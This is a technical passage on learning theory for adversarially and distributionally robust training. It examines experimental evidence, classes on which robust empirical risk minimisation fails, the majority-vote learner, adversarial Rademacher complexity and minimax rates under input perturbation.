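In classification, robust training raised accuracy on unshifted test data by 9.6 percentage points when the training data were clean (from 77.2 to 86.8 per cent), but by only 1.7 points when a quarter of the training labels were reversed (from 81.3 to 83.0 per cent). Ordinary training did better with a quarter of its labels wrong than with none, which is further evidence that much of the gain comes from regularisation. On a third test set, in which half the labels of one class were reversed, robust training raised accuracy from 44.6 to 61.3 per cent with clean training data and from 43.1 to 52.9 per cent at the largest shift probability.

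With ten inputs, α = 2 and 1,000 observations, the theorem's formulas give K of about 19, ten hidden layers and a radius of at most 0.032, ignoring constants. Liu and colleagues instead used three hidden layers with 32, 16 and 8 units and a Lipschitz constant of at most 10. The true regression function is steeper than that in places, since it contains the term 2·sin(2πx₄), whose slope reaches 12.6. They chose the radius by cross-validation from values between 0 and 0.25 in steps of 0.05, so every positive option was above 0.032.

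### Handwritten digits

Liu and colleagues also trained a small convolutional network on 3,000 images from MNIST and tested it on 600. They altered 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the training images and twice that share of the shifted test set. An altered image had a 12-by-12 block of pixels blacked out, a bright patch in one corner, or random noise on every pixel. They also gave some altered images the label of a similar-looking digit, such as 3 for 5 or 1 for 7. They again used cross-validation to choose the radius, from 0 to 0.3.

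The table shows the change in accuracy from robust training, in percentage points.

| Alteration | Share altered in training | Clean test images | Shifted test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacked-out block | 10% | +0.54 | +0.47 |
| | 20% | +0.42 | +0.39 |
| | 30% | +0.67 | +0.59 |
| Corner patch | 10% | +0.87 | +0.93 |
| | 20% | +0.86 | +1.24 |
| | 30% | +0.79 | +0.75 |
| Pixel noise | 10% | +0.91 | +0.65 |
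| | 20% | +0.47 | +0.71 |
| | 30% | +0.74 | −0.31 |

Robust training did worse in one of the 18 comparisons. With 30 per cent of the training images noisy, its accuracy on the shifted test set was 77.78 per cent, against 78.09 for ordinary training. Liu and colleagues report standard deviations of about 0.25 points for each, but with 600 fresh test images per run, sampling alone would give a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. The reported figures are therefore probably standard errors of the averages, and the difference of 0.31 points could easily be chance.

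The average gain was 0.70 points on clean images and 0.60 on shifted ones. If the method mainly protected against the shift, we would expect the gain to be larger on the shifted images.

The theoretical rate is too slow to be useful for images. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so at α = 2 the rate is n^(−1/787), and halving the main term would take about 10²³⁷ times as much data. A useful rate would need to take into account that digit images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values.

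### Measuring the rate itself

Both sets of experiments compare ordinary training with robust training at a cross-validated radius. Each uses a single sample size, so neither can test the predicted rate. For the simulated regressions with Huber or quantile loss, the theory predicts that ten times as much data reduces the main term by only 16 per cent at α = 2, which would be hard to detect.

The experiments do not separate the three terms of the bound either. In a simulation, one could estimate the approximation error by training the same network on a much larger sample, then treat the remaining error at n = 1,000 as estimation error, although optimisation error would complicate both steps.

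The radius at which the networks actually trained is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues' algorithm assigns half the radius δ to the inputs and half to the response. As printed, each step moves an input from its current position and never pulls it back towards its original one. Ten steps in the same direction would move it by about 2δ, four times the δ/2 assigned to it.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) fits a line to the attack success rates of vision models of different sizes, in which the rate falls by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of parameters. This trend does not test how the bound depends on width or K, because the models also differ in their training methods and an attack success rate is not an excess risk.

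*Adversarial Robustness of Nonparametric Regression* (2025) comes closer to testing rates, but it studies smoothing splines and an adversary who corrupts training samples. The spline keeps the best possible rate under one measure of error as long as fewer than about n^(2/5) samples are corrupt, or about 250 when n is one million. The paper's simulations support the theory.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* reports that the three radii described in the previous section all fell roughly like n^(−1/2) in 100 trials at each sample size from 10 to 10,000. The balancing calculation gives the same power at α = 2, although for a different reason.

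The most direct results on error rates are for linear models. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, study squared loss when the adversary can move only the inputs, for Wasserstein orders from 2 to infinity. They prove that with a radius proportional to n^(−1/2), the mean squared difference between the learned and true predictions at the training inputs shrinks at a rate of n^(−1/2) in general, and n^(−1) if the inputs vary enough in the relevant directions.

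The experiments tested both rates at orders 2, 3, 6 and infinity, with ten runs for each order and sample size. The error fell like n^(−1) with ten independent inputs, five of which affected the response, and like n^(−1/2) with two correlated inputs. The order made little difference to the rate.

A bound can be very loose even when its rate is correct. In the second experiment, the noise had standard deviation 0.5 and the true coefficients were 2 and −1. For n = 10,000 and 95 per cent confidence, the theorem requires a radius of about 0.08 at order 2 and bounds the error by 0.84. Ordinary least squares would have an average error of 0.00005 on the same data, and its error falls like n^(−1) even when the inputs are correlated. The robust penalty at this radius causes the slower rate. Stefansson and colleagues leave nonparametric regression, the setting of Liu and colleagues' theorem, to future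 work.

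## Checking a bound against lower bounds and cases where uniform convergence fails

Before relying on a bound, a reader should check whether the class of worst-case losses is small enough for uniform convergence, how much the perturbations add to its complexity, whether any method could achieve a faster rate, and what the bound becomes when the radius is zero.

### A simple class on which robust training fails

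A finite VC dimension is enough for learning under ordinary risk, and Aigner-Horev and colleagues showed that it is also enough under worst-case risk over divergence balls. When an adversary can move the inputs, it is still enough for some learners, but not for robust empirical risk minimisation. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) constructs a class of VC dimension at most 1 on which every proper learner fails. Proper learners, which include robust empirical risk minimisation, must output a member of the class.

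The labels are +1 and −1, and the adversary may move each input anywhere within a ball around it. A classifier's robust loss at a labelled point is 1 if it gives a wrong label anywhere in that point's ball, and 0 otherwise. The construction starts with m points whose balls do not overlap, and defines one classifier for each string of m zeros and ones. For each i where the i-th digit is 1, the classifier outputs −1 at a single point of the i-th ball, away from the centre. It outputs +1 everywhere else. No two classifiers output −1 at the same point. With m = 10, there are 1,024 classifiers, and each ball contains 512 points where one of them outputs −1.

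The VC dimension is at most 1 because at most one classifier outputs −1 at any given point. To label two points in all four ways, the class would need one classifier that outputs −1 at both and another that outputs −1 only at the first. But if the m centres all have the label +1, each classifier's robust losses there are the digits of its string. The class of robust losses therefore produces all 2^m patterns, and its VC dimension is at least m.

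A counting argument shows why a proper learner fails. Take 3m such points and keep only the classifiers that have exceptional points in exactly m balls. Pick one of these classifiers at random, and spread the data evenly over the centres of the 2m balls where it makes no mistake, so that its robust risk is zero. After m observations, the learner has seen at most m centres and must choose a classifier that fails in m balls. It can avoid the balls it has seen, but at least half of the remaining balls also have centres where the data lie, and the learner cannot tell from the sample which ones. On average, at least m/2 of the failures fall among the 2m balls whose centres carry the data, so the average robust risk is at least 1/4. Montasser and colleagues state the result as a robust risk above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. They then combine one such class for every m into a single class,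 still of VC dimension at most 1, for which no sample size is enough.

The excess risk of robust training itself stays large here, so a sharper proof would not help. The cause is classifiers that differ only at isolated points, which have probability zero under P but which the adversary can reach. Norm-constrained networks with a Lipschitz loss do not have this problem, since two networks that are close on the whole cube also have close worst-case losses there. When inputs can move, a bound that measures complexity only by the VC dimension of the hypothesis class cannot hold in general for a proper learner.

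### Learning by majority vote

A learner can succeed if it is allowed to output a classifier outside the class. In the example, a majority vote of any three different classifiers outputs +1 everywhere, because each point is exceptional for at most one of them. The vote has zero robust risk, although each of the three classifiers fails in m balls.

Montasser and colleagues prove that some vote of this kind works for every class of finite VC dimension v and every adversary. If some classifier in the class has zero robust risk, the method is as follows:

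1. For every small subset of the sample, of size proportional to v, find a classifier in the class that makes no robust error on the subset. These classifiers are the candidates.
2. Extend the sample by all the points that the adversary can reach from a training point, with the label of that training point. There may be infinitely many, but the candidates can classify them in only finitely many patterns, so one representative of each pattern is enough.
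3. Run a boosting algorithm. For any weighting of the representatives, some candidate errs on less than a third of the weight, and boosting uses this to assemble a list of candidates of which at least 5/9 are right at every representative.
4. Thin out the list while keeping a majority right everywhere. The number of candidates left is of order v*, the VC dimension with the roles of points and classifiers exchanged.

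Each candidate comes from a small subset of the training points, so about v·v* of them determine the whole vote. The vote makes no robust error on the other training points, which act almost like fresh test data. After a correction for the number of possible subsets, this bounds the robust risk without requiring uniform convergence over the robust losses.

To reach a robust risk of a with probability 1 − η, the method needs a sample of order

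(v·v*/a) · log(v·v*/a) + log(1/η)/a.

For linear classifiers, v* is of the same order as v. In general, v* can be almost as large as 2^(v+1), so with v = 10 it could be around 2,000. If no classifier in the class is perfect, 1/a becomes 1/a², with additional logarithmic factors.

For adversaries with at most k possible moves for each input, the same method improves an earlier bound from order v·k·log k to order v·log k, up to further logarithms. The earlier bound also covers robust empirical risk minimisation, while the new one holds only for the vote. Montasser and colleagues did not know whether a proper learner could do as well, but their construction shows that it sometimes needs at least log k examples.

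A finite VC dimension is not necessary for robust learning either. If the adversary can move any input anywhere, the learner needs to consider only the two constant classifiers. When some classifier has zero robust risk, one observation is enough to choose between them, even if the class contains all functions. In 2019 the best lower bound used a smaller dimension, which counts only labellings that some classifier can maintain over whole balls. The gap between this bound and the upper bound could be infinite. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) restates both main results and still describes the sample size as sometimes exponential in the VC dimension.

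### How much perturbations add to complexity

The class of worst-case losses may be much more complex than the original class, even when its complexity is finite. Adversarial Rademacher complexity is the usual Rademacher complexity computed on the losses after the adversary has moved each input.

For linear classifiers, an attack of size δ adds at most δ/√n times the largest weight norm. If the adversary may change every input coordinate by up to δ, this norm is the sum of the absolute weights, which can reach √d even when the Euclidean length of w is at most 1.

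With d = 784 (as for MNIST images), δ = 0.1, n = 10,000 and inputs of length at most 1, the ordinary Rademacher complexity is at most 0.01, and the attack can increase it by up to 0.028. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018) prove tight bounds for this case in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*. The adversarial complexity is never smaller than the ordinary one, and it must depend on the dimension unless the sum of the absolute weights is bounded.

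*Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) covers other ways of measuring the attack. As Chu restates the result, when the attack is bounded in the r-norm and the weights in the s-norm, the addition contains the factor

max(d^(1 − 1/r − 1/s), 1).

| Attack bounded in | Weights bounded in | Factor for d = 784 |
|---|---|---|
| largest coordinate change | sum of absolute values | 1 |
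| largest coordinate change | Euclidean length | 28 |
| largest coordinate change | largest absolute value | 784 |
| Euclidean length | Euclidean length | 1 |
| Euclidean length | largest absolute value | 28 |

The dependence on dimension disappears when the limit on the weights matches the attack. Yin and colleagues find that the dimension also matters for neural networks, and suggest limiting the sums of absolute weights in those networks too. Liu and colleagues' cap K does this, because their norm for a layer is the largest sum of absolute weights entering any one unit, and they measure moves by the largest change in any coordinate.

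Some early papers on neural networks bounded the complexity of a surrogate, a simpler loss that is at least as large as the adversarial one. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) argues that such bounds do not limit the gap between robust training error and robust test error. Suppose the adversarial loss on the sample is 0.2, the surrogate loss is 0.5, and the surrogate's complexity term is 0.05. The bound on the adversarial test loss is then 0.55, which allows a gap of 0.35, and more data could reduce this only to 0.3. The same paper puts the actual gap at about 20 percentage points for image classifiers, with robust accuracy of roughly 80 per cent in training and 60 per cent in testing, even after efforts to reduce overfitting.

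Direct bounds for networks are harder to prove. Proofs for ordinary losses often remove one layer at a time, and the maximum over perturbations makes this difficult. Covering numbers avoid the problem, since a cover of the networks on the whole cube also covers their worst-case losses, but they depend on the width. For the network with K and width 139, eight hidden layers and a million observations, the width-free complexity bound limited the estimation part of the average excess to 1.34. For losses with a range of 2, a single-scale cover at scale 0.1 gives about 4.0. Switching to ordinary risk therefore lets Liu and colleagues use the width-free bound, but it adds the δK term.

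### The best possible rate when inputs move

An upper bound applies to one method, whereas a minimax rate is the smallest error that any estimator can guarantee over a class of distributions. *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks* (Peng and Yang, 2024) derives such rates from a short argument.

Let f be the true regression function, and let the error be the largest distance between f(x) and the prediction at x′, over all inputs x and all points x′ to which the adversary may move x. Even a learner that knows f exactly can't tell which nearby point was the original input, so its best prediction at x′ is halfway between the largest and smallest values of f in the neighbourhood. The remaining error is half the difference between those values. If f jumps from 0 to 1, predicting f itself gives an error of 1, while predicting 1/2 near the jump gives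 an error of 0.5, which no amount of data can reduce.

Let I(f) be this unavoidable error at the worst x′. Any estimator's adversarial error is at least I(f) and at least its own ordinary error. For the upper bound, Peng and Yang take a good ordinary estimator and replace its value at each point by the midpoint of its largest and smallest values nearby. The new estimator's adversarial error is at most the old one's ordinary error plus I(f). This sum is at most twice the larger of its two parts, so the upper and lower bounds have the same order. In simulations with two inputs, the new estimator had a clearly lower adversarial error than local linear regression. Adding a ridge penalty to the regression barely helped, because the penalty limits the slope of each local fit but not the differences between neighbouring fits.

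Peng and Yang's 2025 paper extends the result to average errors. For the q-th power of the distance, with inputs moved by at most r, the best possible rate is

r^(q·min(1, α)) + n^(−qα/(2α+d)).

The table shows the attack size at which the first term overtakes the second, for d = 4 and n = 1,000,000, ignoring constants.

| Smoothness α | Critical attack size |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.063 |
| 1 | 0.10 |
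| 2 | 0.032 |
| 4 | 0.010 |

The critical attack size is largest at α = 1. As α increases toward 1, the function varies less over the distance an attack can move the input, so an attack must be larger to matter. Once α exceeds 1, an attack of size r still causes an error of order r, but the ordinary error keeps falling as α grows, so a smaller attack is enough to dominate the error.

The shape of the perturbation set hardly matters for these classes. An adversary who can move inputs along only one fixed direction causes an error of the same order as one who can move them in every direction. Direction matters when the smoothness differs between coordinates. If f has smoothness 1 in the first of two coordinates and 1/3 in the second, an attack of size 0.01 causes an error of order 0.01 along the first and 0.01^(1/3), or about 0.22, along the second.

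A good ordinary rate does not guarantee a good adversarial rate. Peng and Yang consider an estimator of a function on [0, 1] that is badly wrong at e^n equally spaced points and accurate everywhere else. The bad points have probability zero, so they do not affect its mean squared error, but an adversary who can move the input by just e^(−n) can always reach one of them. For n = 10, there are about 22,000 bad points and the adversary's reach is 0.000045. The mechanism is the same as in the class of Montasser and colleagues.

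### Comparison with the Wasserstein upper bounds

The minimax rates and the Wasserstein bounds measure different errors. Peng and Yang let the adversary move only the inputs, and they measure the distance from f₀. With a fixed attack size r, this error stays of order r however much data there is, because even a learner who knows f₀ makes it. Liu and colleagues let the adversary change the responses too, and they measure excess worst-case risk, which subtracts the part of the risk that no function in the comparison class can avoid. On bounded data, this excess can tend to zero at a fixed radius. The r term in the minimax rate is therefore not evidence that the δK term in the Wasserstein bound is necessary.

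In 2025, Peng and Yang noted that distributionally robust training had upper bounds but still lacked the lower bounds needed to find the minimax risk. The lower bounds for divergence balls do not fill this gap. They point out that one of these relies on a loss linear in the parameter, which does not fit ordinary regression.

For very small radii, a lower bound follows from the ordinary one, by an argument that is not in these papers. Take squared loss, a Wasserstein ball of order 2, and a true function f₀ in the comparison class with slope at most 1. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. The worst-case risk of the learned function is at least its ordinary risk. Moving a data point by t changes the residual of f₀ by at most 2t, so the worst-case risk of f₀ is at most (σ + 2δ)². Hence

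excess worst-case risk ≥ E|f̂(X) − f₀(X)|² − 4δσ − 4δ².

No estimator can guarantee a mean squared distance below the minimax rate, which is of order n^(−2α/(2α+d)). Ignoring the constant, this is 0.001 for d = 4, α = 2 and a million observations. With σ = 0.5 and δ = 0.0001, the subtracted terms total 0.0002, which leaves a lower bound of 0.0008. The upper bound of Liu and colleagues is about 0.046, more than 50 times as large. At δ = 0.001, the largest radius that keeps their rate, the subtracted terms exceed 0.001, so the argument no longer gives a positive lower bound.

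### What the bound gives at radius zero

At radius zero the worst-case risk is the ordinary risk, so a good bound should reduce to the classical rate. Two of the earlier bounds, Lee and Raginsky's at orders above 1 and Duchi and Namkoong's, fail this test because they grow without limit as the radius approaches zero.

The bound of Liu and colleagues for squared loss stays finite. Setting δ = 0 removes the δK term and leaves the rate n^(−2α/(2d+5α)), which is slower than the classical n^(−2α/(2α+d)). The difference can be traced through the approximating network, which uses a grid with spacing 1/N. Its squared error is of order N^(−2α), and its width is of order N^(d+α/2), so each layer has up to N^(2d+α) weights. Three steps of the proof make the rate slower.

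- **The estimation bound.** The proof bounds the estimation error by the square root of the number of weights divided by n. For ordinary squared loss with bounded noise, the asymmetric split removes the square root.
- **The count of weights.** The network consists of about N^d separate pieces, one for each grid point, but the cover allows a weight between any two units in neighbouring layers. Only about N^(d+α) weights per layer lie within a piece.
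- **The norm cap.** To keep the norms small, each piece multiplies numbers by averaging many ramps in parallel. Without the cap, a deep and narrow network can do the same job with a number of weights that grows only like log N.

The table shows the error after each of these successive changes for α = 2 and n = 1,000,000, omitting constants and logarithms.

| Proof | Rate | d = 4 | d = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
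| As published | n^(−2α/(2d+5α)) | 0.046 | 0.33 |
| With the faster estimation bound | n^(−2α/(2d+3α)) | 0.019 | 0.30 |
| Also counting only weights within pieces | n^(−2α/(d+3α)) | 0.0040 | 0.12 |
| Also without the norm cap | n^(−2α/(d+2α)) | 0.0010 | 0.10 |

The last row gives the classical rate. With 20 inputs, most of the loss comes from counting weights that the approximating network does not use.

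The rate for quantile regression is slower by a further factor. Liu and colleagues show that, if the responses have enough density near the true quantile, the excess risk controls the mean squared distance from the true quantile function. At radius zero, their rate for this distance is n^(−α/(2d+3α)), or 0.14 for d = 4, because the approximation error enters the bound unsquared. If the density is also bounded above, the excess risk of any function is at most a constant times its squared distance from the true quantile function. The approximation error can then enter squared, as it does for squared loss, which improves the rate to the 0.046 in the first row.

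Only some of these repairs work at a positive radius. The faster estimation bound relies on an identity that holds for ordinary squared loss, and the norm cap keeps the worst-case penalty finite. The count of weights does not depend on the adversary, so a learner could make the cover smaller at any radius by training about N^d small networks side by side and adding up their outputs. With d = 4 and the slower estimation bound, the main terms would fall from 0.046 to 0.019. But K would rise from 46 to 139, and the largest radius that keeps the rate would fall from 0.001 to about 0.00014.
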